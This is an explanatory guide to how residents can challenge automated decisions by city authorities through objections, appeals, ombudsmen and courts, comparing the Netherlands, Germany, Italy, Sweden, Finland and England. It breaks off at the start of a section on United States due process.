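# How residents can challenge automated decisions by city authorities: appeal rights, redress channels and their enforcement

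## Automated decisions in cities and the steps open to a resident

An automated decision is a decision by a public body in which software wholly or largely determines the outcome. City authorities make such decisions about parking, schools, taxes, benefits and housing. In most European countries, a resident who disagrees with one can ask the authority to reconsider and then go to an independent tribunal or court. Lawmakers designed these routes before the software existed, for officials who worked through one file at a time. Much of the argument about redress is about how well the routes work when a program treats thousands of files alike.

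Most of the software is fairly mundane:

- For parking fines, a camera car reads number plates and software checks each plate against a database of parking rights, as in Apeldoorn, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Scan car*.
- For school places, software ranks applicants by criteria such as distance to the school, which in Gothenburg in 2020 it measured in a straight line, river or no river.
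- For property valuation, a computer model estimates the value of all homes in one go from recent sales, as the Dutch valuation supervisor explains in Waarderingskamer's *How is the WOZ value assessed?*, and tax bills follow from the result.
- For benefits, a program compares an applicant's answers and data with the legal conditions; about 50 Dutch municipalities share one such program, according to the Algorithm Register.
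- For holiday rentals, software helps inspectors choose which addresses to visit.

### What kind of decision it is

Systems differ both in how the software reaches its output and in how officials use it. Many programs apply rules that people wrote in advance. In The Hague, the decision rules for one benefit for the self-employed come directly from the Participation Act, the Dutch law on social assistance, according to the Algorithm Register's *Application for benefits assistance Bbz maintenance*.

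A learned risk score works differently, because the program derives the weights from past cases. Amsterdam used one when a neighbour or rental platform reported a home as a possible illegal holiday let. A random forest (a model that averages the results of many decision trees) estimated the risk from five years of earlier cases, and inspectors started with the reports with the highest estimated risk. The city has since stopped using it, according to the Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*. The Hague doesn't use a learned score for holiday rentals. Its software links permits to reported overnight stays on a dashboard, and an inspector uses this to pick addresses, according to the Algorithm Register's *Tourist rental*.

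Either technique can serve as decision support, where software advises or selects and an official formally decides, or produce a solely automated decision, one with no meaningful human involvement. Rotterdam's home valuations count as support, at least formally, because a valuer assesses the model's result before the city sends it out, according to the Algorithm Register's *WOZ valuation*. An owner can't easily find out how closely the valuer looked at their home.

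In an ordinary appeal, it hardly matters whether the software follows fixed rules or has learned from data. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compared national experts' answers on two hypothetical cases. In one, an online platform applies fixed rules and refuses a restaurant owner a pandemic grant without giving reasons. In the other, a local authority refuses a kiosk licence based on an AI system's opinion. Almost none of the experts thought the two types of software needed different safeguards. They were troubled by full automation instead. Their answers are lawyers' predictions about hypothetical cases, not court judgments, but they are strikingly consistent across countries with very different courts.

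How a decision is classified matters when a resident wants more than the ordinary appeal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reserves some of its protections, including a right to human intervention, for solely automated decisions. The EU AI Act provides for an explanation when a decision is based on a high-risk AI system, meaning one with a listed use such as school admission or access to public benefits. The Act may not cover a simple rule-based program, and those GDPR protections may not apply if an official was involved in the decision.

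Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, used cases from migration control to show how much falls outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. The British Home Office sorted visa applicants by risk, partly by nationality, and defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto argues that the rule also fails to cover software that flags people for investigation, even though a flag may lead officials to search a couple's home. By the same reasoning, an Amsterdam owner whom the rental score ranked at the top could probably not have contested the ranking under that rule, though the owner could have contested a later fine. National law does not always clarify which decisions count as automated. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, found no statutory definition of an automated administrative decision in Dutch law.

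Residents and authorities sometimes disagree about whether a decision exists. Conticelli's restaurant case is based on a real one in Amsterdam, where a digital form turned down an application for COVID support. When the applicant objected, the authority replied that the form's response was not a decision. The District Court of Amsterdam held that it was, which made objection and appeal possible. A person who never applies has no refusal to challenge. The Dutch municipality of Schagen uses an eligibility checker for benefits, and the one risk listed in the Algorithm Register is that the tool may wrongly discourage someone from applying by leading them to expect a refusal.

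### The usual steps

*The Administration and You* (2024) is a convenient guide to the standard sequence of steps. It is a handbook from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs. Most of its principles come from non-binding recommendations, but it illustrates them with the court's judgments, which bind the state concerned. The handbook applies the same principles to officials and to software of any kind.

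The authority should first notify the resident personally, in plain language, and give its reasons, the available remedies and the deadlines. In most legal systems, a decision made without proper notice is valid but has no legal effect on the resident until they are properly notified. The Council of Europe adds that the authority should disclose its use of an algorithmic system, since residents who do not know about the system cannot ask for a human to review the decision.

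Next, the resident can ask for fuller reasons and for the file (the documents and data behind the decision). Dutch homeowners can get this information comparatively easily. According to the Waarderingskamer's *WOZ appraisal report*, anyone who receives a formal valuation can see the floor area, plot size, year of construction and outbuildings that the municipality used, along with the sale prices of other homes. An owner can therefore spot a wrong floor area without understanding the valuation model.

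A resident who files an objection asks the authority to reconsider its own decision. Competent staff within the authority decide the objection, and they can usually revisit the whole decision, including matters of judgement that a court would leave alone. They can withdraw or replace the decision, and the authority must then act on the new one. Many countries require this step before a court will hear the case. According to the Algorithm Register, one Dutch municipality commits to reassessing a home individually after every objection to its modelled value, so this may be the first time anyone studies that home on its own.

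The weakness of internal review is that the authority judges its own work. In *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom*, a London council refused a woman backdated benefits, the council's review board rejected her appeal, and the High Court declined to intervene. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of her right to a fair hearing because the board was not independent of the council. In Norway, an outside body, the County Governor, hears administrative appeals against some decisions. The body that made the decision must also offer the resident help with the appeal.

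An appeal goes to an independent tribunal or court, whose ruling binds the city. The Council of Europe recommends that this tribunal or court examine both the merits and the legality of the city's decision. Where a country offers only judicial review, the court checks whether the decision was lawful and usually sends an unlawful one back to the city, which may then reach the same result with better reasons.

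A resident can appeal further to a higher court, but often only on points of law or with permission. After going through the national courts, the resident can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which can rule that the state breached the European Convention on Human Rights and award compensation, but cannot cancel a city's decision. The Convention's right to a fair trial in civil disputes covers schooling and social security benefits but not ordinary tax disputes, so a homeowner who contests a valuation for tax purposes depends mainly on national law.

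### Routes beside the appeal

Residents can also complain to several other bodies, but they should still watch the appeal deadline, because such a complaint does not normally stop it from running.

An ombudsman investigates whether the authority acted lawfully and fairly, and then recommends a remedy. The recommendation is not binding, but it can have a wider effect than a judgment in one case because the ombudsman can propose changes to the practice behind the decision. The Council of Europe wants ombudsmen to have access to the impact assessments and audits of a city's algorithmic systems, and the expertise to understand them.

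A data protection authority decides whether the city handled personal data lawfully. It can order the city to change or stop the processing, and the city must comply unless a court overturns the order. The authority does not retake the city's decision, so a fine may still stand even if the data handling was unlawful. The process can also be slow. In a Belgian case about a permit zone in the municipality of Dilbeek, the authority's disputes chamber asked for an investigation in February 2023, and in October 2024 the inspector general ordered the municipality to suspend the processing, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Beslissing ten gronde 56/2026* (2026).

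Elected councillors can question the city's executive and vote to change a policy or its budget. These votes can bind the executive within the council's powers, but councillors cannot ordinarily cancel an individual resident's fine. They also may not know which automated systems the city uses. In *Algorithms and Local Government* (2021), researchers for the Dutch liberal party D66 found it hard to establish how widely municipalities use algorithms. They supplied questions that local representatives then put to their councils.

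A resident can claim damages in court, and the court can issue a binding order for the city to pay compensation. The resident must show that something the authority did or failed to do directly caused them a loss and, in most cases, that the conduct was unlawful or negligent. The Council of Europe holds that a city that buys its software from a company remains liable for the decisions the software makes.

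### Deadlines, payment, proof and standing

Four legal rules decide a good many cases before anyone discusses the algorithm.

National law sets the time limits for a challenge, which vary with the type of decision. A resident who misses the deadline usually cannot challenge the decision, however serious the error. The Council of Europe recommends that a request for internal review pause the deadline for going to court. The European Court of Human Rights has also set some limits on how states apply deadlines. In *De Geouffre de la Pradelle v. France*, the authorities notified a man of a decision only after his time to appeal had run out, and the court found a breach of his right of access to a court.

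Suspensive effect means that the authority cannot enforce a decision while a challenge is pending. The Council of Europe treats suspension as the default on appeal unless the law provides otherwise, which it often does. Dutch cities that use scan cars do not suspend the duty to pay when a motorist objects, the national data protection authority reported in *Inzet van scanauto’s voor parkeerhandhaving* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). When a challenge does not suspend the decision, the resident can ask a court for interim protection, and the judge weighs the likely harm and the prospects of the appeal against the public interest in enforcement. In *Rousk v. Sweden*, the authorities auctioned a man's apartment over a tax debt while his appeal was pending, and the European Court of Human Rights found that they had violated his rights. Suspension is of little use against a refusal. Suspending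 the rejection of a school application does not give the child a place, so the parents need an order that grants one provisionally.

The burden of proof determines who loses if a disputed fact remains unproved. Under the Council of Europe's principle, an authority that imposes a fine or other sanction must prove both the breach and the resident's responsibility for it. Someone who applies for a benefit more often has to show that they meet the conditions. Residents also face a practical difficulty, because the city usually holds the data, the settings and the records of what the program did.

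Standing is the right to bring a challenge. Courts generally require a sufficient personal interest, which a person who receives a fine or refusal clearly has. Standing is harder to establish for a neighbour, or for an association that objects to the system as a whole. The test can be generous. In the Dilbeek case, the inspectors considered that a resident who wanted access to the permit zone had enough interest to complain, even though his refusal meant that the municipality had never processed his data.

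An invented case shows how the rules interact. Mrs Dorn receives housing support from her city. A national register still lists her adult son at her address, so the city's software counts his income, ends her support and issues a demand for repayment of €2,400. The decision letter gives her six weeks to object. In week two she asks for the file and finds that it includes the salary of her son, who moved out a year ago. She objects in week five and encloses his tenancy agreement. She clearly has standing because the decision concerns her own support.

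Under the law of this imaginary country, her objection halts the repayment demand but does not restart the monthly payments. She asks a judge for an interim order and gets one because she would otherwise fall behind with her rent. The city has to prove that it has grounds to reclaim the money, and she has to prove that she still qualifies. The city rejects her objection, saying that it must follow the register. She appeals, and the court annuls the decision. The city could take the case to a higher court but pays instead, though the register still lists her son at her address.

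People have long disagreed about whether these routes are good enough. Many in continental Europe think ordinary administrative appeals suffice, because authorities must give reasons and hear the resident whatever tool they use. In common-law countries, some place similar trust in tribunals, judicial review and due process. Other lawyers argue that residents need specific rights against automated decisions, such as rights to an explanation and a human review. Campaigners for collective challenge want one action against the faulty system, so that residents do not each have to contest their own result. Others, who focus on design, would build the means of challenge into the service, so that residents can correct an error before or soon after it does harm. Defenders of mass administration reply that cities can decide millions of small cases at a bearable cost only if they can limit individual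 challenges.

The disagreement is over four questions. The first is whether wronged residents object at all, and the second is whether those who object can prove that the system was wrong. The third is who must correct a decision that several agencies made jointly. The fourth is whether, when a resident wins, the city carries out the ruling and corrects the same error in everyone else's files.

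## The view that ordinary administrative appeals suffice in continental Europe

Lawyers who consider ordinary administrative appeals sufficient argue that the same rules apply whether a person or a program makes a decision. A resident who loses her housing support loses the same money either way. A clerk has to hear her, establish the facts with care and give reasons, and on this view the city owes her the same when a program decides. She can challenge either decision in court.

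Ordinary appeals also have a practical advantage. To use a right that covers only solely automated decisions, or only high-risk AI, a resident must first win an argument about the software, which she is badly placed to do. In an ordinary appeal, she does not need to know that the city used a program, let alone prove that it malfunctioned. She only needs to show that the outcome is wrong, for example because her flat is smaller than the city thinks or her son has moved out. The same appeal works even if the program is a crude one with three fixed rules.

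The claim is largely accurate as a description of the law. A comparative study published in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* in 2026 put the same hypothetical cases to experts on eleven jurisdictions: seven EU member states, the EU itself, the United Kingdom, China and the United States. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, found that none of the eleven exempts automated decisions from judicial review. According to Conticelli, many of them hold the authority equally accountable in law whatever form the decision takes.

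Estonian judges have already applied the idea. In 2022 opponents of tree felling, backed by an NGO, argued in the Tallinn Administrative Court that AI had unlawfully approved the felling. The court held that an authority remains responsible for a decision that a program proposes, the Estonian expert reports in Zußner and Wang (2026), *Case 1*. The court then examined the program, which checked felling notices against the rules and passed problem cases to an official (Zußner and Wang (2026), *Case 2*). The challengers lost, but they would have had a good case if the program had failed to pass on a notice that needed the full procedure.

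### Objection and appeal in five countries

The principle is much the same across the continent, but the procedures are not. These are the general rules for a resident who contests a city's decision:

| Country | Before court | Time limit for court | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Objection within six weeks | Six weeks from the decision on the objection | Annul, order a new decision, decide the matter itself, or annul but leave the effects in place |
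| Germany | Objection within one month, in states that still have this step | One month | Annul, order the city to grant what the law requires, or order it to decide again |
| Italy | Usually no compulsory step | 60 days | Annul; order a specific decision only if the city has no discretion left |
| Sweden | No separate step; the appeal goes in through the authority | Three weeks | Replace the decision in an ordinary appeal; only annul it in a legality review |
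| Finland | Request for review, within 30 days in general and 14 days under the Local Government Act | 30 days | Annul or amend in an ordinary appeal; only annul in a municipal appeal |

Some fines and taxes have their own rules. An Italian motorist, for example, can contest a parking fine before a justice of the peace within 30 days or before the prefect, the central government's local representative, within 60.

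#### The Netherlands

Dutch law relies heavily on the objection procedure. Objecting is free, the authority must normally offer a hearing, and officials reconsider the decision using current facts. They have six weeks to decide after the objection period ends, or twelve if they use an outside advisory committee, and can extend either deadline by six weeks. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* cites Dutch scholars who regard this compulsory step as a key means of catching automated errors early.

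The resident can then appeal to the district court. Parliament wrote the General Administrative Law Act mainly for human officials, and judges have adapted its general duties to software. The duty to give reasons now extends to the data and assumptions behind an automated outcome, according to Verboeket and van den Brink. They add that the Council of State, which is both the government's legal adviser and one of the country's highest administrative courts, has hinted that a city may find its automated decisions harder to defend if it never assessed the system's likely effects.

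Administrative courts hear challenges to decisions in individual cases. A city's choice to use an algorithm does not legally count as such a decision, so anyone who wants a ruling on the system itself must go to the civil courts. A resident who contests her own bill can still ask the administrative judge to examine the general rule behind it. If the rule is unlawful, the judge annuls her bill but leaves the rule in force for everyone else.

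Privacy-Web's *Wetsvoorstel versterking waarborgfunctie Awb* welcomes a bill to strengthen the safeguards in the Dutch General Administrative Law Act (Awb) as a valuable step for algorithmic decisions. This is consistent with the view that ordinary appeals suffice, since the remedy for a weak general law may be to strengthen it.

#### Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act specifically covers fully automated decisions. It grew out of a 2016 tax reform that let tax offices issue assessments without human involvement. Because Germany tries to keep its tax, social welfare and general procedure codes consistent, lawmakers added similar provisions to the welfare and general codes, which took effect in 2017. Cities follow their states' procedure acts, most of which have the same rule.

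Section 35a allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (room to judge whether an open-ended legal term fits the case). The German experts in Zußner and Wang explain that the legislators did not trust a program to weigh competing considerations or interpret vague terms. They wanted full automation only where the facts lead to a single lawful outcome.

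Section 35a sets a strict rule for fully automated decisions, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report that German authorities have barely used fully automated systems. Decision support, by contrast, has spread to many fields and meets few legal barriers. They warn that officials may stop exercising their own discretion and accept what the software recommends. Section 35a does not cover that situation, because an official still formally decides.

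German law also imposes different duties on authorities when they use automation. Since 1976 the Act has let authorities that issue decisions with automatic equipment skip the hearing, and omit the reasons if the circumstances do not call for them. Lawyers read these exceptions narrowly, and one leading commentary calls the exception for reasons dead law. Another provision, added alongside section 35a, helps the resident by requiring an authority that uses automatic equipment to consider relevant facts she raises that the program would not have picked up.

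The objection lets the authority review whether its decision was sensible as well as lawful. It generally suspends enforcement, though not for taxes and other public charges. Several states, including Bavaria, have abolished it in most fields, so residents there usually go straight to court. A resident must make clear that she is contesting the decision. In the hypothetical bonus case, the restaurant owner asked the office why the platform had turned her down, and the German experts did not count this as an objection. She would have one month to act, so she could lose the case if she only asked for an explanation. The limit would be a year if the decision did not properly explain how to challenge it.

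In February 2026, Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice published a draft bill that would lower the formal requirements for challenges and give courts stronger means of enforcing judgments against the state, according to PwC Deutschland's *Draft bill for fundamental modernization of proceedings before administrative courts* (2026).

#### Sweden

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act has expressly allowed automated decisions since July 2018, but municipalities could at first make little use of this. They act through committees of elected members, and the Local Government Act let a committee delegate decisions only to people, such as its own members or municipal employees. In July 2022 an amendment allowed committees to delegate decisions to an automated process as well, except on questions of principle, which the committee must still decide itself.

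The amendment specified who may decide but did not change the routes of appeal. A resident sends an appeal to the authority, which must correct an obvious and significant error if it can do so quickly and simply, and otherwise forwards the case to the administrative court. In an ordinary appeal, such as one about social assistance, the court can replace the decision. Many other municipal decisions can only be reviewed for legality. Any member of the municipality can request this review, even without a personal stake, but the court can only annul the decision.

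#### Finland

Finland found its general law wanting before it legislated. In 2019 a Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the tax administration for automating decisions without an adequate legal basis. Parliament then amended the Administrative Procedure Act and the law on public information management, with effect from May 2023. An authority may now automate a decision on these main conditions:

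- The case raises nothing that needs individual consideration, or an official has already considered those points.
- The program follows processing rules that the authority drew up in advance from the applicable law. This rules out a model that learns its own criteria from past cases.
- A private person can ask for a review free of charge, and a human decides it. The condition falls away if the applicant got what they asked for.
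- The authority tells the person that it decided the case automatically.
- Before it switches the system on, the authority takes a formal decision to do so, names who is responsible and publishes that decision.

Finland kept the ordinary remedy but made it a condition of lawful automation. An authority may not automate a decision against a resident unless she can have a human review it. Finland's example only partly supports the view that ordinary appeals suffice, because Parliament did not think the existing duties were enough by themselves.

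### How Italian judges drew rules for algorithms from general law

Italy went furthest without a statute. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry hired teachers in bulk and used software to assign them to posts across the country. Some teachers received posts far from home that did not match their stated preferences, and they were given no explanation of how the software had assigned them. They sued, and in April 2019 the case reached the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

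In ruling 2270/2019, the court held that authorities should use software for large numbers of standardised cases, because the constitution requires good administration and efficiency is part of that. It also set conditions for letting a program decide. The formula in the software is a legal rule, even though it is written as mathematics, so it must meet the standards for any administrative rule, including publicity, reasonableness and proportionality. The authority has to weigh the interests involved when it designs the program, and then keep testing and updating it. A judge must be able to examine how the authority built the program, what data went in and whether the rule makes sense. None of this is possible if the rule is unknown, so the people affected must be able to know it. The court found the procedure unlawful because nobody could reconstruct how the program had assigned the teachers.

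In December 2019 the court extended this reasoning in rulings 8472 and 8473. An authority has to explain the formula in words that show the legal rule behind it, and it cannot plead the supplier's confidentiality, since a company that provides such a tool accepts the consequences. The court also settled on three principles for algorithmic decisions:

- People must be able to know that an algorithm is in use and understand its logic.
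- The algorithm must not be the only basis of the decision, so a human must be able to check, confirm or overrule it.
- The algorithm must not discriminate.

This is probably the best evidence that general administrative law can adapt to software. The judges adapted it in eight months, without new legislation. However, they based the principle of human involvement on Article 22 of the GDPR, which is the kind of special right that supporters of ordinary appeals consider unnecessary.

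Italian judges also accept more automation than German law does. Ferrari Zumbini notes that they allow a program to handle discretionary matters if the authority meets requirements of transparency, participation and non-discrimination. Parliament has since become more cautious, and Law 132 of 2025 allows authorities to use AI only to support a person's decision. The Italian expert in Zußner and Wang observes that the courts have worked out how to review programs with fixed rules, but not yet how to review systems that learn from data.

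### Where the remedies agree and where they fail

One hypothetical case in the comparative study concerns a restaurant owner who is refused a €5,000 bonus. All the continental experts thought she could go to court, and several expected the court to settle whether she should have the money. An Austrian court would establish the facts and decide for itself. A German court would order the bonus if she met the conditions and otherwise uphold the refusal, even if the authority had broken procedural rules.

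They agreed less about whether the authority should have heard her before deciding. The expert on EU law thought that an EU body that did the same would have breached her right to be heard. German courts see no duty to hear an applicant before refusing an application, because the refusal does not interfere with an existing right. Most German legal scholars disagree with the courts, but for now a refused applicant can rely less on the duty to hear than someone whose benefit the city stops.

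The bus stop case turned out very differently. A city redraws its bus network with an AI program that nobody can explain, and an elderly resident finds that her stop is now 900 metres away. The answers collected in Zußner (2026), *Case 4*, show her claim failing in several countries before a judge would even look at the program:

- In Austria, the law on bus services gives passengers no individual rights, so she has no remedy. She can only ask the city for information about its reasons.
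- In Germany, a court would reject her claim as inadmissible. The duty to provide public transport serves the public at large, and administrative courts in Aachen and Münster held in 2006 and 2007 that it gives individuals no right to sue.
- In Estonia, she would probably lack standing, and the expert thought political pressure on the city more promising.
- In Spain, she could complain to the city council, but a complaint is not a legal remedy.

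A Dutch resident would do better, because moving the stop requires a traffic order, which she could appeal. She would struggle to challenge the new timetable, because she would have to show an interest distinct from that of other people along the route. In an appeal against the order, the court would give the city considerable latitude and would not require proof that the move was necessary. But the city would have to show how it had weighed the interests listed in the Road Traffic Act, and it could hardly do that if it relied on a program it did not understand. The Dutch experts thought the order unlikely to survive an appeal.

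Sweden and Finland, which the study did not cover, avoid the standing problem in another way. Any member of the municipality can bring a municipal appeal, provided that a municipal body made the decision and it is open to this kind of appeal. The resident would still have to show that the decision was unlawful, not merely inconvenient for her.

Supporters of the ordinary appeal can fairly reply that she would have lost in Austria or Germany even if human planners had moved the stop, because the law treats both cases alike, as they say it should. But equal treatment may leave residents with less protection than before, because automation changes when the important choices are made. Ferrari Zumbini points out that when a city automates a discretionary task, it has to fix in advance how much each factor counts. For a bus network, it has to decide whether to favour short journeys, low costs or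 wide coverage. When an official weighed such factors case by case, the person affected could appeal the decision. Program settings affect everyone at once, and in Austria or Germany a resident may have no standing to challenge them until they produce a decision about her personally.

### When the court finds only that reasons are missing

In the licence case, the authority refuses a woman a licence to run a kiosk, telling her only that it would be contrary to the public interest. The continental experts who assessed these reasons thought them inadequate. It is less clear what she would gain by winning, because if a court annuls the refusal for lack of reasons, the authority can write better ones and refuse her again.

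This can happen under Dutch law. The court can overlook the missing reasons if their absence did her no harm, though the Dutch experts in Zußner and Wang thought the fault here was too basic for that. It can also annul the refusal but leave its effects in place once the authority has explained itself in court, or pause the case and give the authority a deadline to repair the decision. If the repair succeeds, the court annuls the original refusal and she still has no licence. Italian courts have also accepted explanatory notes that an authority supplied after an automated decision, but they may still annul the decision if the later reasons differ from the ones that actually led to it.

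Supporters reasonably answer that courts can often do more than send the case back. An Austrian administrative court has to decide the application itself. It does not let the authority add the missing reasons later, and it cannot order a new decision. In the bonus case, a German court would order payment if the law entitled the applicant to it. If the authority still had discretion, the court would order a new decision and forbid the authority to use the algorithm for it. German law also allows an authority to defend its decision only with the considerations it really had at the time, so an official cannot later invent a justification for an outcome that the program produced.

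Even late reasons may show an applicant that she ticked the wrong box, or what she would have to change before applying again. An appeal that ends in a well-founded refusal has not failed just because the applicant did not get the licence.

The view that ordinary appeals suffice is convincing where the law allows only one correct outcome, as it does for most parking fines and many benefits. The judge can then work out what the resident should have received, so missing reasons matter less. The view is weaker where the city has discretion, because the judge cannot weigh factors such as location and the applicant's circumstances on the city's behalf. The applicant may wait many months and gain little more than a better explanation of the decision.

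Even in Germany, the outcome of a challenge depends on how much the official contributed to the decision. The German experts treated the licence refusal as fully automated, which made it unlawful under section 35a because the authority had discretion. Conticelli reads the same facts as a semi-automated procedure, in which the program produces a recommendation and the authority decides. On her reading, section 35a would not apply, and the applicant would have to argue that the refusal lacked reasons. A city could then avoid German law's strictest rule on automated decisions by having an official sign the program's recommendation.

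## Tribunals, judicial review and due process in common-law countries

English law has no general code of administrative procedure like the Dutch or German ones, so how a resident can challenge a decision depends mostly on the kind of decision it is. Parliament has set up independent bodies to hear appeals against some council decisions and left the rest to judicial review. Where such a body exists, the case for relying on ordinary appeals is at least as strong as on the continent.

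| Council decision | Who hears an appeal | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Parking penalty | Traffic Penalty Tribunal or London Tribunals | Order the council to cancel and refund the penalty |
| Housing benefit | First-tier Tribunal | Retake the decision |
| Council tax reduction | Valuation Tribunal | Change the amount |
| School place | Independent appeal panel | Require the school to admit the child |
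| Help for a homeless household | County court, after an internal review | Cancel or change the decision, but only for an error of law |
| Priority on the housing waiting list | No appeal body | Only judicial review or the ombudsman remains |
| Social care budget | No appeal body | Only judicial review or the ombudsman remains |

The council review boards that the European Court of Human Rights criticised in *Tsfayo* no longer exist. Parliament replaced them in 2001 with the independent tribunal that now hears housing benefit appeals.

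### An English parking penalty, step by step

Suppose a motorist, Mr Hale, pays for parking by phone, but a fault keeps the payment out of the council's records. A parking officer enters his number plate, her device shows no payment, and she leaves a penalty charge notice on his windscreen. The charge is £70, or £35 if he pays within 14 days.

A motorist can first challenge a penalty charge notice informally by sending the council a message with his parking receipt attached. Councils usually hold the discount while they consider a challenge, according to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Does it cost anything to appeal*. He should still write quickly, because Isle of Wight Council's *Appeal your Penalty Charge Notice* warns that a motorist who challenges between day 15 and day 28 and fails must pay the full amount.

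If nobody pays or challenges the penalty within 28 days, the council can send a Notice to Owner to the vehicle's owner, who may not have been the driver. The owner then has 28 days to make formal representations. The *Civil Enforcement of Road Traffic Contraventions (Representations and Appeals) (England) Regulations 2022* list the grounds, which include these:

- The contravention did not happen.
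- The recipient did not own the vehicle at the time.
- The charge was higher than the law allows.
- The council broke the required procedure.

Even if no ground applies, the owner can ask the council to cancel the charge for "compelling reasons". The council has 56 days to reply. If it misses that deadline, it legally counts as having accepted the representations and must cancel the notice and refund any payment.

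If the council rejects his representations, Mr Hale has 28 days to appeal. London Tribunals hears London cases and the Traffic Penalty Tribunal hears those from the rest of England and from Wales, according to the government's guide *Appeal against a penalty charge notice*. Wandsworth Council's *How to challenge a Penalty Charge Notice (PCN)* describes the adjudicator as an experienced lawyer independent of the council. Mr Hale's receipt shows that he paid, so the adjudicator must allow his appeal and can direct the council to cancel the charge, which the council must do immediately.

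If a motorist broke the rule but had a good excuse, such as a medical emergency, the adjudicator can only recommend that the council cancel the penalty. The council has 35 days to respond, and the law again treats silence as acceptance. If the council refuses and gives reasons, the motorist cannot appeal to the adjudicator against the refusal.

When a camera records the contravention, the council posts the notice and the owner goes straight to formal representations. The owner can ask to watch the recording free of charge or to receive still images from it. The footage is useful evidence in a dispute about whether the car was in the bus lane, but less useful in one about an out-of-date permit database, because it doesn't show the permit data.

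The procedure gives a motorist short deadlines, a free appeal to an independent lawyer and a binding order, which is nearly everything that supporters of ordinary appeals could want. Its main drawback is that Mr Hale would usually lose the discount if he lost at the tribunal. He would then owe the full £70, so by appealing he risks an extra £35.

### English decisions without a tribunal

A disabled resident who disagrees with her social care budget cannot appeal to a tribunal, although the sum at stake may be a thousand times larger. Many English councils have calculated these budgets with a resource allocation system, which converts the answers in a needs assessment into points and the points into money. In *R (Savva) v Kensington and Chelsea* (2010), the Court of Appeal accepted such a system as a starting point but required the council to explain how it had reached the final figure. Two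 years later, the Supreme Court dismissed a disabled man's challenge to a budget of about £85,000 a year from Cambridgeshire, largely because the council had by then explained its calculation. As in the Dutch and Italian cases, a late explanation can be enough for a court to uphold the decision.

Anyone who wants judicial review must ask a court for permission to bring the case promptly, and within three months at the latest. The loser usually pays the other side's costs. The judge does not decide what care the resident needs.

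Judicial review has one advantage over Germany's section 35a, which stops applying once an official makes the final decision. English courts can still examine how the official used the software. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) bases this point on the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which a minister ordered a council to go ahead with a school reform it had dropped after an election. The minister doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He lost because he had not found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

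Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should inquire into the system as well as the resident's circumstances. The official would need some basis for thinking the system is reliable and suits the task. This would fill a gap, because UK data protection law, like the GDPR, reserves some safeguards for solely automated decisions.

These challenges are hard to win because the courts demand little of councils. A resident must show that no reasonable council could have thought it knew enough to decide; showing that further checks would have been sensible is not enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more important information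 about it becomes to a rational decision. That is plausible where a council never tested its software. But a resident whose council ran a weak test would probably lose under the existing standard, and Craig's proposal would help her more.

The *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) from the Law Commission, England's official law reform body, also describes judicial review as poorly suited to automated decisions. It calls a coherent legal framework for these decisions "the most significant current challenge in public law". It is often unclear whether a public body may even use software to perform a particular statutory function. The commission plans to start by identifying the main systems in government and the legal barriers they face. It may then recommend a general framework, reforms for particular departments or only a guide to good practice.

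A new law is unlikely soon. The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists the project among 20 under way in April 2026, but the commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) sets no target for publishing a consultation paper or report on it in 2026–27. The commission has also paused a separate project on internal reviews, which settle far more social security cases than tribunals do. The New Zealand Law Commission is carrying out a similar review of government decisions, covering both full automation and software that only advises officials.

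### What the English ombudsman can do

The other route for decisions without a tribunal is the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates whether a council's fault, typically delay, ignoring evidence or misapplying a policy, caused someone an injustice. The service is free, but the resident must normally complain to the council first and go to the ombudsman within 12 months of learning of the problem. The ombudsman does not usually take a case that a tribunal could hear, so Mr Hale could not go to the ombudsman instead of the parking adjudicator.

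The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's standard of proof helps residents who have never seen the software. *What do complaints teach us about end of life care?* explains that investigators gather evidence from the council and decide what is more likely to have happened. But the ombudsman cannot replace a decision that the council reached properly, however harsh it is. A resident with a low care budget has a good complaint if the council left out her night-time needs, but a poor one if it counted all her needs and was ungenerous.

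The ombudsman can recommend an apology, a payment, a fresh decision or a change to the council's procedures. The main sanction for a council that refuses a recommendation is publicity. Leicester City Council initially refused the recommendations in a homelessness case but later accepted them, according to the ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* (2026). The Council of the Isles of Scilly paid only part of a recommended sum, and paid it late, which led to a second public report, according to The MJ's *Ombudsman issues 'rare' second report criticising council*.

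Before using any of these routes, a resident has to suspect that something went wrong. The Public Law Project's *What we do* describes people who cannot challenge decisions because they cannot find out how public bodies use automation. This matters less at the parking tribunal, where Mr Hale needs only his receipt, than in judicial review, where the whole case may be about the council's use of the system. In September 2026, the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* similarly found that patchy law would leave some people harmed by AI without redress, and called for an AI Act and a new regulator.

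### Due process in the United States

American residents can rely on the Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids states, and therefore cities, from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts treat a benefit as property if the law entitles the recipient to it.

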